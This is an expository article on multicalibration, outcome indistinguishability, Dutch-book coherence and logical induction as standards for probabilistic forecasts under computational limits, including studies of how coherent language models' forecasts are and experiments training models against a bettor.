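# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as coherence relative to efficient tests

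## Forecasts, tests and limits on computation

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are standards for judging probabilistic predictions, such as a forecast of rain or a patient's chance of surviving five years. Theoretical computer scientists introduced multicalibration in 2018 and outcome indistinguishability two years later. Each standard requires the predictions to pass every test in some class, which normally contains only tests that need a limited amount of computation. Two other standards judge probabilities by the bets that someone could make against them: Dutch-book coherence, which philosophers and statisticians have discussed since the 1930s, and the logical induction criterion, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2016. Comparing the four gives some idea of how coherent a reasoner with limited computing power can be.

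### Hidden outcomes

Suppose a hidden rule determines which borrowers in a population will repay their loans, and that half will repay and half will default. A lender who knew the rule would forecast 1 for every repayer and 0 for every defaulter. Now suppose that no efficient procedure, even with everything in a borrower's file, can guess the outcome correctly noticeably more than half the time. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a case like this in *Outcome Indistinguishability* and conclude that a forecast of 0.5 for everyone captures the best computationally feasible understanding of it. That forecast is off by exactly one half for each person, but an observer with limited computing power could not distinguish the rule's outcomes from coin tosses.

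One can build such a population using cryptography. Each borrower has an identity number, and a scrambling function combines that number with a secret key to produce one bit, 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Anyone with the key can quickly compute every outcome, but someone without it who has watched a million borrowers repay or default can predict the next outcome no better than a coin toss.

Each case x (a borrower, a patient, a day) has a yes-or-no outcome y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Nature* is the unknown process that produces cases and outcomes, and p*(x) is the true probability under Nature that case x has outcome 1. A *predictor* is a function p that gives each case a probability p(x). Nature may be random or deterministic. For the borrowers, p*(x) is always 0 or 1, while the lender's p(x) is always 0.5.

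The obvious way to judge p would be to measure its distance from p*, but nobody ever observes p*. Scoring the forecasts against outcomes does not get around this. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, recall a standard identity for the average squared error of a predictor, where E stands for an average over cases:

E[(y − p(x))²] = E[(p(x) − p*(x))²] + E[(y − p*(x))²]

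The term E[(p(x) − p*(x))²] is the predictor's own error, and E[(y − p*(x))²] is the randomness in Nature, which no predictor can remove. For the lender who forecasts 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.25, which is all predictor error under the hidden rule and all randomness under coin tosses. The lender sees 0.25 either way and cannot tell an irreducibly random world from a deterministic one that is too complicated to predict.

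More detailed data about each case can make a probability harder to check. If a file records only age and income bracket, many borrowers share a file, and p* for that type of borrower is the fraction who repay. With a genome or a full transaction history on file, each person is the only one of their type, and an outcome such as five-year survival is observed only once. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, give the example of sepsis. No two patients have the same medical history and sequence of vital signs, so there is no general way to verify a forecast for one of them. They doubt that such "individual probabilities" are philosophically coherent. They instead ask which tests true probabilities would pass, keep the ones that data can settle, and look for predictors that pass those.

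### Calibration

The oldest test of this kind is calibration. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, the events given a probability of 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time in the long run. Formally, a predictor p is perfectly calibrated if E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs, which means that the average outcome among the cases with forecast v is v.

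Suppose it rains on six days out of ten. Ann forecasts 0.6 every day. Ben forecasts 0.8 on the five days when the barometer is falling, and four of those turn out wet; he forecasts 0.4 on the other five, and two of those turn out wet. Ann and Ben are both calibrated over the ten days, although on any given morning they disagree. There is no contradiction here, as Gopalan and Hu point out in a similar case, because the two records average over different sets of days. (Ten days are far too few to judge anyone by, of course. Even if the chance of rain really is 0.6 every day, exactly six wet days in ten come up only about a quarter of the time.)

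Ben is the more useful forecaster, with an average squared error of 0.20 against Ann's 0.24, but their calibration is the same. A forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated, so Dawid treats calibration as a minimal desirable property that is not enough to make forecasts good.

Ann's forecasts fail an easy test, though. On the five days with a falling barometer, they imply three wet days, and there were four. Multicalibration builds on this idea by requiring calibration inside every group in a chosen class, so what it demands depends on which groups are in the class. The class cannot include every group, because then only forecasts that match the outcomes themselves would pass. For example, "borrowers who will in fact repay" is a group, and within it the lender's forecast of 0.5 meets an average outcome of 1. The lender's forecast is defensible only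 because nobody can pick out the future repayers with a feasible amount of computation, so the theory needs a way to measure how much computation it takes to pick out a group.

### Counting the cost of a computation

One measure is *circuit size*. A logic gate takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. For instance, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A circuit is a network of gates, and its size is the number of gates. A circuit of four gates can decide whether two bits differ. Chaining 99 copies of it gives a circuit of 396 gates that decides whether a 100-bit string contains an odd number of ones. In general, though, an arbitrary rule on 100-bit strings needs a circuit not much smaller than a table with an entry for each of the roughly 10³⁰ strings.

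A circuit handles inputs of one fixed length, whereas *polynomial time* describes how an algorithm's running time grows with the length of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length, such as its cube. For an input of length 100, the cube is a million, while 2 to the power 100 is about 10³⁰. Computer scientists commonly use polynomial time as their working definition of "efficient". The definition is generous, since an algorithm whose running time grows as a large power of the input length is too slow in practice. It also concerns only growth, so on its own it doesn't limit the number of steps at any particular length. Results on multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability often state an explicit circuit size, while the logical induction criterion uses polynomial time.

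What the borrower example assumes depends on which of these measures is used. If the observers run in polynomial time, the example assumes that some scrambling function withstands every polynomial-time attack. Nobody has proved this, though most cryptographers accept it. If the observers are circuits up to some fixed size, no assumption is necessary. We can toss a coin for each borrower in advance and record the results in a table. For a large enough population, almost every such table will defeat all the circuits of that size or smaller, because there are vastly more tables than circuits.

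### When two sources of data look the same

Cryptographers had to define what it means for something to look random to an observer with limited computing power. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) wanted an encryption scheme under which an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and has the encrypted message cannot learn anything about the original. In a public-key scheme, anyone can encrypt, so an adversary with unlimited time could always recover the message by trial and error. The guarantee must therefore be limited to what the adversary can feasibly compute.

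Two sources of data are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test, an algorithm that outputs 0 or 1, outputs 1 with almost the same probability on a sample from either source. A pseudorandom generator, the standard example, stretches a short random seed of, say, 128 bits into a string of a million bits. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a test with unlimited time could distinguish its outputs from truly random strings almost perfectly by checking each string against the full list of outputs. If the generator is secure, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. Whether the string counts as random then depends on the computing power available to test it.

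Dwork and colleagues apply this notion to forecasting. Whereas in pseudorandomness a simple deterministic procedure imitates true randomness, here a simple random model imitates Nature, which may follow a very complicated deterministic law. For each case x, the model tosses a coin that lands 1 with probability p(x). Outcome indistinguishability requires that no algorithm in the test class can tell the tossed outcomes from Nature's. Rothblum, who co-wrote the paper, observes in a later survey, *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, that one can therefore learn an *incorrect* model that no efficient inspection can refute.

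Plain calibration fits the same pattern. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs (forecast, Nature's outcome) have the same distribution as the pairs (forecast, tossed outcome). An observer who receives only forecasts and outcomes then cannot tell the two worlds apart, even with unlimited computing power. Computing power starts to matter when the observer also receives the case itself, such as the barometer reading or the borrower's file, because there are then unlimited patterns to look for.

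### Probabilities as prices

The other tradition starts from betting. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. An agent whose probability of rain is 0.6 will buy or sell the ticket for 60 cents, whichever the other party chooses. A buyer at that price gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it stays dry. By the agent's own probability, the buyer's expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the approach to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and de Finetti identified degrees of belief with such prices.

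If the same agent also prices a ticket on "no rain tomorrow" at 50 cents, a bookmaker can sell the agent both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay a dollar, so the agent loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together guarantee a loss is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti called an agent's probabilities *coherent* if no Dutch book against them exists.

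That requirement is demanding when the bets concern mathematics. Consider the claim that the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7. Nobody knows a feasible way to compute it, and since there are ten digits and no apparent pattern, 10 percent looks like the sensible probability. Yet the claim is either true in every possible circumstance or false in every one. If it is true, a bookmaker who knows this buys the ticket from the agent for 10 cents and collects a dollar, so the agent is certain to lose 90 cents. If it is false, the bookmaker sells the agent the ticket, and the agent is certain to lose the 10 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a Dutch book requires only that the bookmaker know a logical fact that the agent does not. Full coherence therefore requires the agent to know every logical truth.

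The digit of π and the borrowers pose the same difficulty. In both cases the answer is already settled, but finding it takes more computation than anyone can do, so the sensible forecast is an intermediate probability. That forecast still fails an ideal standard, because the standard allows a test nobody can run or a bet nobody could find except by luck.

### The question

An ideal reasoner with unlimited computation passes every test and never offers a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. What standard should replace that ideal for a reasoner with limited computation?

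A reasoner with limited computation should still be held to some standards. Ann's neglect of the barometer and the two clashing rain prices take little computation to detect and fix, so even a limited reasoner has no excuse for them. Garrabrant and colleagues recount that the philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, called for weaker versions of the Dutch-book requirement for roughly this reason. One natural way to weaken it is to limit the challenger's computing power, so that the reasoner has to withstand only the tests or bets that such a challenger could find. How much computation the reasoner then needs, relative to the challenger, depends heavily on what the challenger may look at.

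The four standards each forbid something different:

- *Dutch-book coherence* forbids any set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose money whatever happens.
- *Multicalibration* forbids a substantial gap between forecasts and frequencies inside any group in the test class.
- *Outcome indistinguishability* forbids any algorithm in the test class from telling Nature's outcomes apart from outcomes drawn from the predictor, beyond a small tolerance ε.
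- *The logical induction criterion* forbids any polynomial-time betting strategy from making unlimited profits at the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount.

Of these, only Dutch-book coherence places no limit at all on the challenger's computing power.

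## Dutch-book coherence and bettors of limited power

Suppose an agent prices one-dollar tickets on several claims, and will buy or sell any number of them, even a fraction of one. A *bettor* decides how many tickets to trade on each claim. Write xᵢ for the number of tickets the bettor buys on claim i (a negative number means that the bettor sells), qᵢ for the agent's price, and wᵢ for the truth of the claim, 1 if true and 0 if false. The bettor's profit is

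x₁(w₁ − q₁) + x₂(w₂ − q₂) + … + xₙ(wₙ − qₙ)

A *world* is any logically possible combination of truth values for the claims. A Dutch book is a choice of tickets that gives the bettor a profit in every world. The rain example, with prices of 0.6 for a claim A and 0.5 for not-A, has two worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A bettor who sells the agent one ticket on each claim gains 10 cents in both.

### Which prices are safe

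The agent's prices can be plotted as the point (0.6, 0.5). The weighted averages of the two worlds form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the two prices add up to 1. With more claims there are more worlds, and all their weighted averages together form their *convex hull*, a solid shape with the worlds at its corners. Ramsey stated the idea behind the central theorem in 1926, and de Finetti proved it in 1937: for any finite list of claims, no Dutch book exists exactly when the agent's prices lie in the convex hull of the worlds. The weights are a probability distribution over the worlds, so the safe prices are the ones that agree with some distribution.

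Prices inside the hull are safe because they are weighted averages of the worlds. If we average the bettor's profit over the worlds with the same weights, each wᵢ averages to qᵢ, so every term in the profit averages to zero. The profit therefore can't be positive in every world.

Now suppose the prices q lie outside the hull, and let m be the nearest point of the hull. Consider the plane through m at right angles to the line from q to m. No world lies on the same side of this plane as q, because a step from m towards such a world would bring us closer to q, and m is the closest point. If the bettor buys xᵢ = mᵢ − qᵢ tickets on each claim, the profit in every world is therefore at least the squared distance from q to m. For the prices (0.6, 0.5) the nearest point is (0.55, 0.45), so the bettor sells 0.05 of a ticket on each claim, collects 5.5 cents and pays out 5. Multiplying the stakes by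 20 gives the 10-cent book again.

The same geometry gives a reason to care about coherence apart from betting. Moving incoherent prices to the nearest coherent ones lowers their total squared error whatever happens. If A is true, moving from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) lowers the error from 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 to 0.405. If A is false, the error falls from 0.61 to 0.605. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends this result from earlier work by Predd and colleagues.

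Coherent prices can still be terrible forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent.

### How much a bettor can take

A bettor with a Dutch book can make the profit as large as they like by raising the stakes, so a measure of incoherence needs a cap on the stakes. The usual cap lets the bettor buy or sell at most one ticket in total, split among the claims in any way. Against the prices 0.6 and 0.5, the bettor does best by selling half a ticket on each claim, which guarantees a profit of 0.05.

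That is also the distance from the agent's prices to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change in any single price. The two prices must fall by a total of 0.10 to become coherent, so the smallest change that works is to lower each by 0.05.

In general, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with one ticket in total equals the smallest d for which some coherent prices differ from the agent's by at most d on every claim. The bettor can't guarantee more than d because the average gain is at most d per ticket when worlds are weighted by the probabilities behind those coherent prices. The bettor can guarantee d by the minimax theorem for two-player games, where one player chooses the bets, the other chooses the weights on the worlds, and it makes no difference who moves first. Dragonevskiy traces the equivalence back to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002.

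Andrews and Sarkar found a small book of this kind in a language model's forecasts. The model gave probability 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The probabilities of the two separate ranges add up to 0.7833, so a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range is sure to gain about 0.011. Andrews and Sarkar find the best book by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. Adding more claims can raise the guaranteed gain but never lower it, so the measured incoherence depends on which claims the model was asked about.

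### Why coherence is hard to check

The linear program needs a constraint for every world. Four return ranges give only four worlds, but 100 yes-or-no facts that can vary independently give 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Computer scientists call deciding whether a list of prices is coherent *probabilistic satisfiability*. This problem is NP-complete, a result Dragonevskiy credits to papers by Georgakopoulos and colleagues in 1988 and Pitowsky in 1991. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, and such a problem is NP-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP.

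If prices on n claims are coherent, a mixture of at most n + 1 worlds reproduces them. Anyone given those worlds and their weights can check the arithmetic, so deciding whether prices are coherent is in NP. The problem is also NP-hard, because satisfiability, the original NP-complete problem, reduces to it. Suppose an agent is given a list of conditions such as "A or B or not-C" and prices each one at 1. A weighted average of zeros and ones equals 1 only if every value with positive weight is 1, so the prices are coherent exactly when some world satisfies all the conditions at once. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether such a world exists.

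Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always tell coherent prices from incoherent ones. This limits the bettor as well as the agent. A Dutch book may exist that nobody can find, and a bettor who finds one by chance may have no quick way to confirm that it pays in every world.

The hardness result concerns checking prices that come from somewhere else, so it does not quite support Dragonevskiy's conclusion that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to a point. An agent can write down a thousand worlds at random, keep the list, and price each claim at the fraction of listed worlds in which the claim is true. If the claims combine independent yes-or-no facts using "and", "or" and "not", each price takes a thousand quick evaluations, and the prices are perfectly coherent however many claims there are. They are also useless, since they ignore everything the agent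 knows. Computing coherent prices that reflect the agent's knowledge can be very hard, because the listed worlds must then fit a body of accepted facts, and finding even one such world can again require solving the satisfiability problem.

### Bettors who handle only a few claims

One way to weaken the bettor is to limit the number of claims in a book. Dragonevskiy considers bettors whose books contain at most k claims, linked by one of a fixed list of inference rules. With k = 2, a bettor can exploit inconsistent prices on a claim and its negation, or on two phrasings of the same claim. With k = 3, it can also exploit inconsistent prices on a conjunction and its parts, or on "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C".

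The payout of a book on a few claims depends only on whether those claims are true, so the theorem of Ramsey and de Finetti applies to each small group separately. Dragonevskiy showed that the most a k-claim bettor can be sure of winning, per unit staked, equals the largest distance from coherence within any permitted group. The agent is therefore safe from these bettors exactly when the prices in every permitted group are coherent by themselves, which is called *local consistency*. For a fixed k, checking this takes polynomial time. A list of 1,000 claims has about 166 million groups of three, but each group has at most eight worlds.

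Prices that are coherent on every small set of claims can still be badly incoherent overall. Let A, B and C be three switches, each up or down, and suppose the agent prices "A differs from B", "B differs from C" and "A differs from C" at $0.80 each, for tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true. Any two of these claims can take any combination of true and false, so every pair of prices is coherent, and a bettor who can handle only two claims has no Dutch book. But each switch has only two positions, so at most two of the three claims can be true. A bettor who sells the agent all three tickets collects $2.40 and pays out at most $2, so the agent loses at least 40 cents.

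The same construction works for bettors who can handle many more claims. With 101 switches in a ring, the agent prices each of the 101 claims "this switch differs from the next one" at $1. Any 100 of the claims can be true together, since the switches can alternate along the ring, so no bettor limited to 100 claims has a Dutch book. All 101 cannot be true, because the number of changes around a ring is always even and 101 is odd. A bettor who sells all 101 tickets therefore collects $101 and pays out at most $100.

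Finding that book takes hardly any computation, although it requires checking the whole ring. The book against a price of 10 percent on a claim about the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰ involves only that claim, but nobody has the computing power to find out which side of the bet to take. The number of claims in a book is therefore a poor measure of how hard the book is to find. Dragonevskiy excludes cases like the digit of π with a fixed list of inference rules, whereas the logical induction criterion limits the bettor's running time.

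### Coherence over time

Prices can also clash with later prices. Suppose the agent prices rain on Saturday at 0.6 today. Tomorrow it will read a barometer, which it expects to rise or fall with equal probability, and it always moves its price to 0.7 after a fall and to 0.3 after a rise. The average of tomorrow's prices is 0.5, which is not today's price. A bettor who knows this habit can make three trades:

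- Today, sell the agent a ticket on rain for 60 cents.
- Today, buy from the agent, for 50 cents, a contract that pays tomorrow's price of the ticket.
- Tomorrow, spend the payout from the contract, 70 or 30 cents, on buying a rain ticket from the agent.

The two rain tickets cancel, and the bettor is 10 cents ahead whatever the barometer reads and whether or not it rains. Philosophers have known of constructions like this since the 1970s. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (November 2026), Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues worked out how much such a bettor can take from an agent that must always hold enough money to cover the contracts it has sold.

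They call a forecasting procedure coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it will make after its next update, where the average is over the new data that the procedure itself expects. Let TV be the *total variation distance* between the current prediction and that average, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The largest share of the agent's wealth that a bettor can be certain of extracting is

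TV / (1 + TV)

If the agent starts with one dollar and the bettor trades α tickets, the agent has 1 − α·TV left and may have to pay out α. The bettor can therefore trade at most 1/(1 + TV) tickets, at a profit of TV each, for a total of TV/(1 + TV). For the rain forecast TV is 0.1, so the bettor can take 0.1/1.1, or about 9 cents of every dollar. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of trades does better. Even an agent that is certain today that it will rain, and is bound to be certain tomorrow that it won't, can lose at most half its wealth this way.

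This bound covers one round of updating, and the bettor needs to know how the agent updates. Learning this for a large statistical model requires running the update many times. To measure incoherence in practice, Reason and colleagues simulate new data from the model's own predictions, update the model on it, record the change in its prediction, and repeat. For a coherent model, the changes average out to zero. Their *incoherence ratio* is the squared size of the average change divided by the scatter of the individual changes around it. A ratio of 1 means that systematic drift contributes as much to the updates as the response to the data does.

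They applied the measure to several kinds of model on eight tabular datasets. Methods that apply Bayes' rule exactly had ratios indistinguishable from zero. On the regression datasets, the median ratio was 0.47 for nearest-neighbour prediction and 0.90 for CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Approximately Bayesian models did not always have low ratios. BART, a Bayesian tree model that reruns a random sampler at each update, had a median of 0.71, whereas ordinary logistic regression was below 0.01. More accurate models were not always more coherent. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets. But on every classification dataset, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a less accurate Bayesian approximation.

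Incoherence can change what someone does when they choose an action before an update and judge it by the predictions that come after. Reason and colleagues study the example of choosing which data to collect next. A common rule picks the data with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, which is the uncertainty of today's prediction minus the expected uncertainty after the update. Another version of the rule replaces today's prediction with the average future prediction. The two versions always agree for a coherent model, but they can rank the options differently for an incoherent one, because its average future prediction varies between options while today's prediction is the same for all of them.

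One experiment tested both rules on the same model, a Bayesian regression with an approximation that ignores correlations between its parameters. The model started with 25 data points, and each rule selected 100 more, one at a time. The usual rule selected worse data than random choice would have. With the other rule, the model almost matched exact Bayesian inference.

They then compared eight approximate models on 1,000 synthetic problems, and the two rules disagreed on between 26 and 80 percent of choices, depending on the model. The usual rule did worse on average, but its loss per disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and was not correlated with the incoherence ratio. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet the rules disagreed on 80 percent of choices for one and 26 percent for the other, and the loss per disagreement was more than eight times as large for the first.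 This makes sense, since a large gap between present and future predictions doesn't change the choice if the gap is the same for every option. Incoherence over time is a reason to check a model's decisions, but it is a poor predictor of how much worse those decisions will be.

### Dutch books against language models

A Dutch book guarantees a profit whatever the outcome, so researchers can test the coherence of language models' forecasts without waiting for events. Andrews and Sarkar showed models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges, taken singly or combined, give 14 events, and they asked about each event in a separate session. Over 100 combinations of stock and date, the guaranteed profit per unit staked averaged 0.002 for the most coherent of 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for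 the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Further tests with GPT-OSS-120B suggest where the incoherence comes from. Questions linking two stocks or several days raised the profit, even when Andrews and Sarkar held the number of questions fixed. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise it about tenfold. One of the worst was a note in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70 percent. Random variation explains little, since 95 percent of answers were identical across five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single query, the incoherence almost vanished.

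In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (October 2026) reported a similar contrast for questions about world events. They tested three models on 30 scenarios of three types: a claim and its negation, two wordings of the same claim, and a series of claims that each imply the one before. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and scenario type. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave 35 percent to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by September 2026 and 88 percent to there being none. When they asked the same questions within one chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one of the 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model. They counted every violation, however small, so these rates don't measure how much money a bettor would make.

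Filbry and colleagues also studied how models revise probabilities as evidence comes in. In one task, a model receives the exact statistical properties of several invented proteins, along with a measurement, and has to work out which protein produced it. When Gemma answered directly, it gave the two remaining candidates 64 and 36 percent, where Bayes' rule gives 97 and 3. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it got the exact answer.

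These models can apparently follow the rules of probability when related questions appear in the same chat. It is less clear whether their answers should be coherent across separate chats, because that depends on whether we should treat the chats as one agent. Andrews argues in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that a test should give the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across different roles. But in the experiments above, the instructions were the same in every session. Also, if a company sold tickets at its model's prices, a bettor could buy them in two separate chats, and the company would have to honour them all.

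Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for why a model might give the same claim different probabilities in different contexts. Imagine training text by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it, each with a recognisable style. If a model predicts this text as well as possible, its answer will depend on the style of the question, because the style indicates which author is likely to be answering. It might give the claim a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. A bettor could then buy a ticket on the claim at 30 cents in one style, sell the same ticket at 70 cents in the other, and keep the difference. More data would not remove the discrepancy, because the model's predictions of the text are already as good as they can be.

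Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the model is being perfectly rational here, since style is evidence about the author. But asking in Russian instead of English provides no evidence about the height of a mountain, and training on text prediction alone doesn't teach the model which differences in wording to ignore. The argument shows that such clashes can survive perfect training, but not that they cause the incoherence in real models, which have usually had much other training as well.

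Incoherence can also appear when several models share the work. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a system that forecast which sector would produce the largest IPO by an American AI startup in 2026. Each of four specialist models had information about only its own sector, and their four probabilities added up to 2.5. This is the same problem as in the three switches example. Kotawala proves that when components answer separate sets of questions, the coherence of each component guarantees a coherent whole only if no logical relation connects one component's questions to another's.

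To see how often this happens, Kotawala took four mid-sized models, made each model's answers coherent, and then drew the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model. The combined answers were incoherent in 94 percent of cases where exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, 66 percent of cases with a claim and its negation, 43 percent of cases with questions linked by "or", and 33 percent of cases with questions linked by "and". A stronger set of models reduced the average distance from coherence by 39 percent on the several-outcome questions, but 98 percent of those cases were still incoherent to some degree.

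If someone supplies the list of logical relations, moving the prices to the nearest coherent ones takes about a millisecond. This repair raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115 per bet for a gambler who divides a stake in proportion to the quoted prices, but by only 0.006 for gamblers who made the prices coherent themselves before betting.

### Training a model against the bettor

Dragonevskiy proposes penalising the model during training by the profit that a bettor could make from its answers. Five experiments test this idea, each with success criteria that Dragonevskiy recorded beforehand in dated files, though not in a public registry. The experiments used small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

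The first experiment tested whether there was a problem to fix. Dragonevskiy had decided to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model. The medians were between 0.000 and 0.024, so by that criterion there was no problem. Dragonevskiy then looked through the data and found larger profits between formats. Betting against the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen2.5 on the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format earned an average of 0.15 per unit staked, which corresponds to an average gap of 30 percentage points between the two prices. For the 7-billion version the figure was 0.064, with the largest disagreements on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers and almost none on capital cities. Dragonevskiy had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than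 the experiments that followed.

The second experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on factual questions and penalized it by the profit of the best two-claim bettor. On new claims paired with their negations, the bettor's median profit fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on the factual questions alone. But two of the four runs collapsed. Some collapsed models gave every claim a probability of one half, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer corresponded to the truth. The penalty doesn't prevent either failure, because the bettor can't profit from either.

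For the third experiment, Dragonevskiy added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth is known. This time all the criteria were met, with eight of ten runs staying stable and factual accuracy slightly higher than without the bettor. A later run with the accuracy penalty but no bettor makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Before training | Factual questions only | With accuracy penalty | With accuracy penalty and bettor |
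|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The accuracy penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negations but none of the improvement on the clash between formats, which comes from the bettor. Dragonevskiy had also predicted that training against two-claim bettors would not protect a model from three-claim books. The prediction held for conjunctions in the second experiment. It failed for chains of comparisons such as "taller than", which the model handled more coherently without any training on them.

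The fourth experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model and was less successful. The bettor's profit on negations fell to zero, but accuracy on facts dropped to near chance in one of the four runs. In a small follow-up with different penalty weights, none of four runs had this drop. Back at 1.5 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy replaced the ready-made bettor with a small neural network that had to choose from an unlabeled mix of genuine books and decoys. It learned to put 75 percent of its stakes on genuine books, and training against it worked about as well as training against the exact bettor.

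The fifth experiment repeated the main result on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family, and re-examined the low profits that the first experiment had found within a single format. Dragonevskiy measured how far each answer was from 50 percent and found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere. Such a model can look coherent simply because its probabilities are extreme. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer, gave much more confident answers about real facts than about invented people and places.

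## Multicalibration

Predictions about individuals can be unfair for two reasons. The data may reflect past discrimination, or the learning algorithm may add unfairness of its own. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to deal with the unfairness that comes from the algorithm. (Their paper appeared at a conference in 2018.)

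Their main example is a community whose members are poorer than average and less likely to repay a mortgage. A bank may focus entirely on telling good borrowers from bad ones outside this community, and give everyone in it the same low forecast, the community's average repayment rate. That forecast is calibrated within the community, but it is too low for the members who could easily repay, and the bank rejects them along with the rest of the community.

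Checking calibration separately for each race or gender doesn't prevent this, because the creditworthy members of the community are a subgroup that nobody has listed. Checking every possible subgroup would be too strict, since "people who will repay" is one of them. Suppose an auditor later finds a group of people who repaid more often than the bank forecast. The bank may have missed something in their files, or the people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the bank responsible for every group that an efficient computation could have picked out from the files in advance, and for no others.

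Some rival definitions of fairness require equal error rates, for instance that the average forecast for people who repay be the same in every group. This usually conflicts with calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 on each of ten days in another, and it rains on eight days and two days respectively. The forecasts are calibrated, and nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, but the average forecast on dry days was 0.8 in the first city and 0.2 in the second. The true probabilities p* pass every multicalibration test but usually fail the equal-error test. This also limits multicalibration, because if past discrimination has left a community with low incomes, accurate forecasts will reflect it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that some situations call for deliberate correction instead.

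### Definitions

A *group* S is a set of cases, and the test class C is a collection of groups, each containing at least a fraction γ of the population. C might contain every such group that a circuit of a fixed size can recognise, or every such group defined by a combination of four attributes, such as "self-employed, under 30, renting, no earlier loan". The groups can overlap.

A predictor p is *multiaccurate* with tolerance α if, for every group S in C,

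|E[p(x) − p*(x) | x in S]| ≤ α

The average of p* over a large group is close to the fraction of positive outcomes in that group, so we can use data to check whether the condition holds.

Multiaccuracy is easy to satisfy with bad forecasts. Suppose everyone in S has a true probability of 0.5, and a predictor gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average forecast is right, although the predictor has invented a difference between identical people. Multicalibration rules this out by comparing forecasts and outcomes separately at each forecast value. A predictor is *multicalibrated* with tolerance α if, for every group S in C and every value v,

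|E[v − p*(x) | x in S, p(x) = v]| ≤ α

after one sets aside at most a fraction α of each group's members.

If a predictor gives everyone a slightly different forecast, there are no sets of people with the same forecast to average over. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width λ and compare the average forecast with the average true probability in each bin. They ignore any bin that holds less than a fraction αλ of the group. With α and λ both at 0.1, for example, there are ten bins, and they ignore any with less than 1 percent of the group. Since there are 1/λ bins, the ignored ones together hold at most a fraction α of the group. Replacing each forecast with the average forecast in its bin then gives a multicalibrated predictor with tolerance α + λ.

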